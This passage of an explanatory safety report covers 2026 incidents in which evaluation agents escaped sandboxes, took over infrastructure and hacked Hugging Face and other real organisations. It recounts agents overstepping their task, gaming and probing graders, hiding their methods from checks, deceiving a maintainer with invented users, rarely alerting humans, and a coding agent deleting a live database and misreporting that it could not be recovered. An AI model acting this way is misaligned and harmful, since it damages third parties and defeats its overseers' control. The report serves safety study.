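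Speed mattered because the agents could replace a failed approach almost at once. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reports 17,613 recovered actions over four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour, with a peak on 11 July. The true number is probably higher because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

### The controls that held

Even with administrator-level access, the agents could not do everything they attempted. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the attack on another production worker, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for the cluster's stored secrets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports 84 refused operations against stores of credentials and keys. According to Intelliway, the agents completed no calls that would have changed the company's cloud resources, and a list of approved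 connections protected a database. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to propose a change to private code and set off an automated build, but the change never became part of the product.

Refusals are only partly reassuring, because one success can make up for dozens of failures. Dubach also reports that the agents read a single secret object containing 136 keys.

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or released software. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. Access controls don't fully explain this, because the agents were looking for material about their test and had little reason to touch anything else. Dubach points out that the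 absence of a tampered package doesn't mean the agents lacked permission to alter one. An intruder with the same access who wanted to do damage could probably have done much more.

### What each company noticed

| Date | Company | What it noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
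| 27 June | OpenAI | An alert about scanning of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | The failed repository, then signs of an intruder with administrator control | Took the repository offline and rebuilt it |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several related warning signs in its security data | Shut the agents out, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines |
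| 19 July | OpenAI | Unusual activity by accounts tied to the repository | Began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |
| 20 July | Both | The same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both investigations | Concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

When OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran code at Hugging Face, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack things, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was. Even after the repository failed, the leaders of OpenAI's response did not grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and believes the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

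Hugging Face uses AI to sort through its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. But the agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems for almost two days, mostly over a weekend, before the company locked them out. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

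The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face therefore shut out only the remaining agents, and nobody can say how well it would have coped with the full group.

OpenAI learned of its role in the incident only because its agents attacked again. On 19 July, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

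### A grader the agents could already beat

The agents could have cheated on ExploitGym without attacking anyone. A new message board started in the rebuilt repository on 8 July. Within an hour of its first message, an agent had used ExploitGym's published paper to suggest how the benchmark computes its flags. Another agent later captured the real flag from its own target and found that it matched the flag computed this way. Within hours, the agents could work out the flag for any task they had, even if the task was unsolvable.

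The agents did not rely on these flags. The instructions told them to use the assigned flaw and warned that any other route would fail. They had also read in the paper about the second agent that judges how a flag was obtained, and assumed it would examine their work. OpenAI had not included that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flag it had computed.

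The agents spent days trying to get past a judge that did not exist. They came to regard any agent that had seen its computed flag as spoiled, and warned new agents not to look at theirs. One group built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and stored them in the repository, hoping that the test would load these instead of the originals. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed. Other agents tried to find out how the grader worked. Because an agent stops running when it submits its answer, some left behind small programs that would report to the message board once grading began. After many failures, one of these programs sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. Agents also looked for ways to hide how they had obtained their results, mostly from automated checks and rarely from people.

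By 13 July the agents had found no general way past the imagined check, while Hugging Face had lost control of several clusters. Hugging Face's production system had credentials, access controls and monitoring, yet it was compromised sooner than the grader, which had almost no defences.

The most likely reason is that only Hugging Face's systems gave the agents feedback. Those systems responded to each request with data, an error or a refusal, and hundreds of agents could read the response and try something else. Each agent could submit to the grader only once and was no longer running by the time it was scored. An attacker's progress seems to depend on how much it can learn from failed attempts, as well as on how strong the defences are.

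The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. They were trying to beat a stricter grader than the real one, so their failure doesn't show that the real one was hard to beat. Many also stopped abruptly on 12 July, before finishing their plans. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have gained false scores.

Surprisingly, the agents escaped from the sandbox software, took over the supporting infrastructure and broke into another company without using the simplest weakness in the grader's rule. On 19 July, an agent also took control of its live target machine and the connections to it. Anyone who judged these agents by the number of computed flags they submitted would have badly underestimated them.

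### Solutions or information about the grader

OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers online, and that they inferred Hugging Face might have them. Hugging Face reached the same view from the outside, and the five datasets the agents opened fit this explanation well.

Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' desire to get at the grader. They examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the grader, such as its source code or how it worked, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to get at the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. Many already believed that their task had no solution, so they did not expect to find a correct answer to steal.

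These accounts overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about how the grader had handled it. Many agents also had no clear plan. The first agent to run commands at Hugging Face, for example, reasoned only that old records might contain ideas nobody had tried.

The difference affects how developers could prevent a repeat. An agent looking for a solution is doing what Gui's agents did when they searched the disk for a published fix, but on someone else's servers. Developers could make such attacks less likely by using tasks with no existing solution to find. An agent trying to learn how the grader works would still have a reason to attack, and it would be breaking into one system to prepare an attack on another, as skilled intruders do.

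Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence of the agents' motives, because they could read what the agents wrote while working, whereas Hugging Face had to infer motives from the agents' actions. But the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

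The three investigators also received more records than they could read, covering about 1,300 agents, with many records millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to find and classify the important passages. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the figures of 97 and 89 are rough.

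The investigators had nearly complete data by the end. The records OpenAI first supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, as the investigators said in their draft. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set, and they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to an agent in that set.

### Tasks nobody had solved

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

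The 198 tasks that no model has solved aren't necessarily impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. That is more than the number unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's count of correct answers includes flags that agents obtained by another route. The second explanation seems likely because OpenAI's version of the test had no judge to reject those flags.

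The agent that started the main board in July is a typical case. After hours of work it concluded, apparently correctly, that the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the only output the flaw affected. It then asked other agents for ideas. The spreadsheet agent in May had also turned to the repository because its task was blocked.

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their task was harder and when they worked on it for longer. These two factors are hard to separate, because an agent with an easy task finishes early and has less time to find the board. Either way, the pattern agrees with Thaman's finding that models cheat more when honest work becomes harder. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to keep looking after every permitted approach had failed, and enough time to find something, but did not give them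 any new skill.

This could also happen outside a test, because real jobs are sometimes impossible. For instance, the dental company might ask an agent to restore a record that no backup contains.

### Pooling discoveries

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most agents never took part, though many may not have found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

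Most of the agents seem to have known that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none sent an alert. An agent working alone could not have cited its peers' behavior as a reason to continue, so the board may have affected the agents' willingness to exceed their task as well as their ability to do so.

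Its effect on capability is easier to see. One agent found the leaked credentials and later designed the malicious dataset. Another reproduced the trick and posted the instructions, and a third ran the first commands on Hugging Face's systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol then repeated steps that the research model had worked out.

Suppose that an intrusion needs five discoveries, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone makes all five about once in ten billion tries. Even among 700 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 14 million. If the 700 share what they find, each discovery needs to happen only once anywhere in the group. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%, and the chance of all five is

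(1 − 0.99^700)^5,

or about 99.6%. With a 0.1% chance per discovery instead of 1%, the group would succeed only about 3% of the time. Pooling can turn a group of weak attackers into a strong one, but only if each discovery is within reach of somebody.

These numbers are invented, and they overstate the group's ability by treating the agents as independent. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, so a flaw that one missed was probably easy for the others to miss. Wijk and colleagues also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Some agents overwrote each other's work, and others acted on confident predictions that turned out to be wrong.

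The group could also run experiments that a lone agent had no reason to try. Some agents left programs that reported on the grader, but the reports were useless to those agents because they had stopped by the time any message arrived. Agents recruited others for these experiments that had little budget left or believed their own attempts were spoiled, and pressed them to give up their chance of a score.

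Unlike a disposable sandbox, the repository kept what agents left in it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code left by earlier agents and used them to make themselves administrators again.

Pooling also made the agents easier to notice. Their combined traffic brought down the first repository and led OpenAI to discover the June takeover, which a single careful agent might have kept hidden for much longer.

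## Other incidents in which agents reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days later and described break-ins at three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

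These agents' machines were connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of anything. The agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company, and its instructions did not limit where it could look. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each with one agent working alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

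### Weak targets

| Model | Runs | How it came to a real system | What let it in | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit the task | A file that listed a password | Took administrator control, collected more credentials and read one person's private details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Basic flaws in a public web application | Copied credentials and several hundred rows of data, and in one run deleted a user's account |
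| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published malicious software in a public registry | A security company's scanner ran the software and exposed its own credentials | Entered that company's live database |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Its target shut down after 24 hours, so it searched the network nearby | Credentials on an exposed page and a well-known type of database flaw | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control program |

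None of these break-ins took rare skill. Anthropic describes the techniques in the first three incidents it found as basic, and says the weaknesses included poor passwords and services that required no login. The dental company could easily have a similar weakness. It might not notice an intruder either, since the two victims Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected anything.

The victims could change their passwords and remove the agents' programs, but they could not take back the data that the agents had copied. Removing software also doesn't undo what it did when it ran. The public registry PyPI removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them, and ordinary companies might have suffered more harm.

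In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the fictional company and never found the flag. It then came across the real company and downloaded every user's email address within about 45 actions. The real company was much easier to break into than the exercise. The agent had picked it for its name, not because it looked vulnerable, so the case is somewhat better evidence about ordinary businesses than an attack on a target chosen for being weak. But it is only one company, and Anthropic was looking for successful break-ins.

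The research model had a much wider choice. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one. Suppose that one system in 9,000 has a flaw that an agent can exploit. An agent that wants to break into one particular system will almost certainly fail, but an agent that tries 9,000 systems at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/9,000)^9,000,

or about 63%, of getting into at least one. So the incident is good evidence that an agent can find a victim somewhere on the internet and poor evidence that it could break into the dental company. The true share of vulnerable systems may be higher, because the agent didn't seriously attack everything it scanned.

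Mythos 5 obtained an online identity, which grading sandboxes rarely require an agent to do. It had read that employees of the fictional company would install a certain Python package that did not yet exist, and it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. For this it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The agent looked for free numbers, then for money to buy one, and eventually found an email provider that required neither a number nor payment. About 1,300 of its 1,881 actions went toward getting the account, and about 100 more went toward the break-in at the security company. An agent can evidently get through a stage it has never practised, even clumsily, if nobody stops it.

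### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the models had been misinformed and their reasoning described the systems they attacked as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Its researchers had tested whether this belief explained the attacks by resampling. They cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed some of the evidence in it, and had the model continue from there many times. Where the model needed several more steps, another model generated the responses of the computers it contacted. If the models attacked because they believed the systems were simulated, evidence that the systems were real should have made them attack less.

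Signs that the target was real mostly did not stop Mythos 5 from acting outside the sandbox. When the researchers added such signs just before the agent committed to the malicious package, the share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and even then the agent looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of reruns.

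The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the rest of the record, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

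Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had agreed to take part. The model contacted the company's system in 69% of the unaltered reruns, and in 67% of those where a registration record showed that the business was several years old. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that contact was harmless reading. A stronger message from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it almost never raised that question on its own.

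The research model stopped after recognising a real company's name, which Anthropic's July account treated as a hopeful sign. But in reruns from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have a better-than-even chance of stopping, which is long enough to do a great deal of harm. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

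Telling the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty did help. In every rerun, it gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task as soon as it lost its target, and seven more times after that, but the test software ignored the command because of a fault. Like OpenAI's agents on the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, these agents went outside the exercise after they had no permitted way to continue.

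Reminding Mythos 5 of the rules also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the last thing it had read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task. When three turns of its own work followed the message, it stopped in 40%. A long record of earlier attacks seems to make the model more likely to attack again. Because resampling starts every rerun from such a record, the results are better evidence of how hard it is to stop an attack already under way than of how likely a fresh agent is to begin one.

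They also concern propensity. The servers were real whatever the models believed about them, so the break-ins count as evidence of capability either way.

### Replications from scratch

Anthropic tested fresh agents in simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. A second model simulated the people and computers in each exercise. Anthropic counted the runs in which an agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving somebody or breaking into a third party's system. The share of such runs was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

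Anthropic has several doubts about these rates. The model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed exercise would probably produce less of it. Nobody knows how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the agent correctly wrote that part of the situation was fake, and an agent that attacks a simulated company because it has noticed the simulation may not attack a real one. But Mythos 5 had also written that part of its situation was fake while it was attacking real companies.

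The gap between 82% and roughly 30% is more believable than any of the three numbers, because all three models faced the same kind of set-up. Anthropic is wary of ranking models more finely than that, and two other tests of whether models leave a sandbox show why. In one, which used ordinary software tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 never did. The other used a deliberately weakened sandbox that agents usually had to escape to solve the task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of those scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%, but it also suspected more often that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

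Anthropic replicated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in simulation, with exploits so easy that the test measured willingness instead of skill. None of eight production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is some of the best available evidence that learning to cheat a grader can make a model more inclined to attack real systems. It does not show that cheating makes a model better at attacking them, and a model deliberately trained to cheat has presumably had far more training in cheating than one that learned it by accident.

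Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it suspects reward hacking in flawed training tasks. It also regrets leaving some tasks out of the training for the final version. These tasks were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks later scored better on a test of biased reasoning.

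### The AI Security Institute's incident

At AISI, seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges with open internet access between 25 and 28 July. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those attempts. Mythos 5 was again responsible for most of them, taking 17 in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 attempts, but with so few attempts their true rate could still be several per cent.

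In this case, AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

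The most serious case was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), one of the simulated machines regularly contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code, and the agent wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there belonged to its target. When the maintainer rejected its code, the agent invented other users to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the agent ran out of time. It also sent files and messages to other people in the hope that they or their AI assistants would run its code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent also took some steps to conceal its activity.

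All the serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. As in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 tried to reach a target through software the target might fetch from elsewhere. But PyPI publishes what a registered user uploads and checks it afterwards, while the GitHub project accepted nothing until a person had approved it. Mythos 5 eventually got past the registration forms, but the maintainer refused it. One refusal is weak evidence that people can reliably resist such agents, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance. AISI's own alert came on the fourth day, and its staff then shut everything down within an hour.

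AISI and Anthropic have since rerun this incident, with results that seem to conflict. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports 0 to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found almost no effect from warnings. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample.

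The starting point probably explains the difference, since a warning seems to work if it arrives before the agent has committed to a plan. Anthropic's warning came before the attack began, while Järviniemi and colleagues started their reruns when the agent was about to submit the code. Anthropic also found that once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

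Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about what it was doing. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when a section of the summary was headed with an instruction not to attack. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt real people. A developer who tests a model's judgement by asking it questions may therefore learn little about what it will do several hours into a hard task.

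### Other developers, and tasks that asked for no attack

Irregular's mistake also affected OpenAI, another of its customers. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports OpenAI's August disclosure that some of its models had reached the internet through Irregular's exercises and hacked a real target. Meta and Google have also confirmed cases. Kumari mentions Meta's, which involved its model Muse Spark, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These cases make it harder to blame the incidents on one developer's training, but they add little evidence about how skilled the agents were.

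Anthropic's later findings are more surprising because nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to consult a government property map but could not click through the site as a person would, so it found access tokens and queried the map's server directly. In a statistics task, it requested a token from a state agency's website to get data without paying the fee. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents also meddled with government sites.

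These intrusions were small, and a human programmer in a hurry might have done something similar. They resemble the cheating in coding sandboxes more than they resemble the Hugging Face attack, because the agent was doing an ordinary job, met an obstacle and took a shortcut that was technically available. Unlike in the sandbox cases, the shortcut involved accessing somebody else's computer.

### Counting the incidents

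Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. This search found six of the seven runs described above but missed the set of records that contained the seventh. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

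Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. These rates don't measure how likely an agent is to attack a real company when it has the opportunity, because few of those agents can have had an open connection, instructions to attack and a task they could not finish. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from conditions closer to these, but the two organisations' rates can't sensibly be compared because AISI's figure counts failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

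The wider search could also have missed some incidents. If it misses each incident with probability m, its chance of finding all four known incidents is (1 − m)^4, which is 24% if m is 0.3 and 6% if m is 0.5. Finding all four therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but the search could still have been mediocre. The government cases came to light in October, and the search may have missed them or classed them as less serious. Other searches have been more reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that models exploited various faults in its sandboxes without compromising anything outside them, and METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no agent hacking a third party.

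Unlike simulated networks, these incidents involved real targets whose owners were not expecting a test. They are still a poor guide to how agents used by the public will behave, because in all four of Anthropic's cases and in AISI's, the filters that normally block hacking were off and the agent had instructions to attack something. Anthropic tested the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 against the three incidents it studied in depth, and they would have blocked all three. The unfiltered behaviour is more relevant to predicting what a criminal could do with an open model on private machines, since that criminal would face no such filter.

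Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. Within six weeks, Anthropic changed its view of what caused its four incidents, which is a good reason for someone else to investigate them. METR has agreed to do so independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential records. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### Damage without a break-in

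An agent that already has permission to use a production system can do serious harm without attacking anything. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

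Replit's system had let the agent write to the live database from the start, so it could delete data without escaping a sandbox, exploiting a flaw or stealing a credential. The data could be recovered only because a saved copy existed, and an agent with slightly wider permissions could have deleted that copy too.

Tests suggest that such behaviour has become less common but has not disappeared. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that coding agents using Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions at a rate of 18 to 25%, compared with 40 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. In those tests, the researchers wrote part of the model's response in advance, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

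Agents can make some mistakes with even less access than Lemkin's agent had. Anthropic told its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Engadget, the model used the page's public tip form to claim it had seen somebody who matched the description. The police system marked the message as spam. Otherwise, detectives might have spent days looking for a person who did not exist.

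## Whether cheating in sandboxes overstates or understates the ability

Some of the agents that cheated in sandboxes in 2026 also broke into real companies. These cases don't settle how much anyone can infer from cheating alone about an agent's ability to exploit production systems. Developers often have no other evidence, because they have seen an agent exploit a sandbox but haven't given it access to a production system.

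Getting from "this agent exploited its sandbox" to "this agent could break into a production system" takes four assumptions:

1. The exploit required some of the skill that an intrusion requires.
2. The agent could use that skill on a system it has never seen.
3. The agent could also manage the stages of an intrusion that the sandbox leaves out.
4. The agent would still succeed where failed attempts have consequences.

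If any of these is false, the cheating makes the agent look more capable than it is.

### The case for overstatement

Most recorded cheating did not require the skill to break into a system. An agent that edits an unlocked test file has beaten a visible check, and even a model with about four billion parameters can learn to do that. But a minority of exploits are much harder. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent got from its own environment into another that held the answer. A developer therefore has to judge each exploit separately.

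It is harder to tell whether a skill would work on an unfamiliar system, because a model in training may make thousands of attempts in sandboxes with the same layout. It may learn where that layout is weak without learning how to look for weaknesses. This doubt applies even to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model during the period when agents could leave each other messages and reach the internet through the package repository. The model had therefore already practised on the kind of product it later broke into. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, extends the point to the whole attack, arguing that the agents used tactics they had learned in training and testing, and that human hackers have used many of the same methods for decades.

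Two facts count against this. After OpenAI rebuilt the repository and closed the known routes, agents quickly found a new one. They also got far into Hugging Face's internal systems, which OpenAI had not built and no training task had included. Practicing on one layout may limit agents less than it seems, since many companies run the same commercial software. The age of a method also makes no difference to the dental company if the method still works there.

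Sandboxes also leave out some stages of an intrusion, and an agent that can't do those stages could cheat on every task and still fail to complete an intrusion at the dental company. But agents have sometimes managed a stage they had probably never practised, as Mythos 5 did when it spent most of a run getting an email address. An intruder can also skip some stages. For example, someone who finds an administrator's password in a public file doesn't need to expand the permissions of a receptionist's account.

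Free retries and the absence of defenders are the strongest reasons to think that cheating in sandboxes overstates ability. In the earlier calculation, defenders who noticed one failed try in 20 cut an agent's chance of success from 98% to 29%. Breakthrough Journal adds that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had almost unlimited computing budgets, and OpenAI confirms that it let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. One counterargument is that a determined attacker can also pay for long runs, and that real defenders are often slow, as several of the summer's victims were. Cheating in an undefended sandbox is a poor guide to how an agent would do against a company with a good security team, but a better guide when nobody at the company reads the logs.

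### The case for understatement

An agent under test has no reason to try harder exploits once it has the score, so its cheating shows only the minimum it can do. Exploiting an unlocked test folder takes very little skill, so a highly capable agent and a much weaker one can get the same result.

However, exploiting an easy target is no evidence that an agent could exploit a hard one. Testing that requires making the target harder. When researchers hardened graders and told agents to attack them, two strong models stopped succeeding on KernelBench, so they apparently had no better exploits to use there, but one of them still sometimes beat the graders of Terminal Bench.

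Agents also choose the easiest exploit that they expect to work, which may still be difficult. OpenAI's agents attacked two companies' infrastructure because they expected a judge to reject the flags they had computed.

A sandbox also gives an agent little to attack. Many have only one container and one account, which hides an agent's ability at the stages of an attack they omit, such as moving through a network. But a small sandbox has few places to search, so the agent soon finds whatever flaw there is, and this exaggerates its ability to find flaws.

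The best argument that cheating in sandboxes understates the ability is that production systems contain many mistakes. OpenAI blames many security gaps on human error, on staff who change something without realising that it affects security, and on unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks to leave an opening. Exposed credentials seem to be easy to find. In May, agents on unrelated work found six Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet, and in July another agent found 14 more. On 19 July, agents noticed that the operating system on one of OpenAI's own research machines had a recently published flaw, and they adapted a public exploit to take control of the machine. An agent that fails to cheat in a sandbox without such mistakes might still get into a company's systems that have them.

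The reply is that having many openings mainly helps an intruder who will accept any victim, like the Anthropic model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets. An intruder who wants the dental company's patient database needs an opening that leads there. Companies can also search for their own mistakes first, and OpenAI recommends continuously running agents that try to break their security rules. But a small company may never do this, and an old password in a forgotten file can remain valid for years.

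The two cases are compatible because they start from different observations. Someone who concludes that an agent could hack a company because it edited a test is probably overestimating it, but someone who rules that out because the agent did nothing worse may well be underestimating it.

### How far an exploit should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the kind of exploit matters. In this example, an agent is capable if it could break into a company like the dental booking service, and a new agent has a 30% chance of being capable before any testing. This figure and the ones that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

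Take an easy exploit, such as editing a test, that 90% of capable agents and 60% of incapable agents use. After seeing it, the chance that the agent is capable is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69,

or about 39%. Now take a hard exploit, such as escaping from the container, that 50% of capable agents and 5% of incapable agents use. The chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15/0.185,

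or about 81%.

The size of the change depends on how many times more common the exploit is among capable agents than among incapable ones. That ratio is 1.5 for the easy exploit and 10 for the hard one. Capable agents use the easy exploit more often than the hard one, but it is much weaker evidence of capability because so many incapable agents use it too.

An exploit of the grader's rule will usually resemble the easy case. Defeating the sandbox software is stronger evidence that an agent could exploit a production system, though less so if the developer left a program running with administrator rights. Breaking into supporting infrastructure through a previously unknown flaw is stronger still, because the agent has then attacked something close to a production system. The main things left to infer are how it would cope with defenders and with an unfamiliar network.

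Counting exploits can be badly misleading because an agent that has learned one trick tends to repeat it. If an agent edits ten tests this way, the last nine edits add almost no evidence of ability. If the ten edits were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the estimate from 30% to 96%. A developer who wants to estimate ability should give much more weight to the hardest exploit an agent has managed than to how often it cheats.

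When a developer hardens a sandbox, for example by locking the test folder, fewer agents cheat, but those that still do have probably done something difficult, so each exploit is stronger evidence of ability. The rate of cheating can therefore fall even as agents get better at hacking.

### The production-scaffold finding

These calculations assume that agents use every exploit they can, but agents often don't. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's finding that attacks on infrastructure can be more than a hundred times rarer under ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task) than under the simpler prompts used in research. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could also reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

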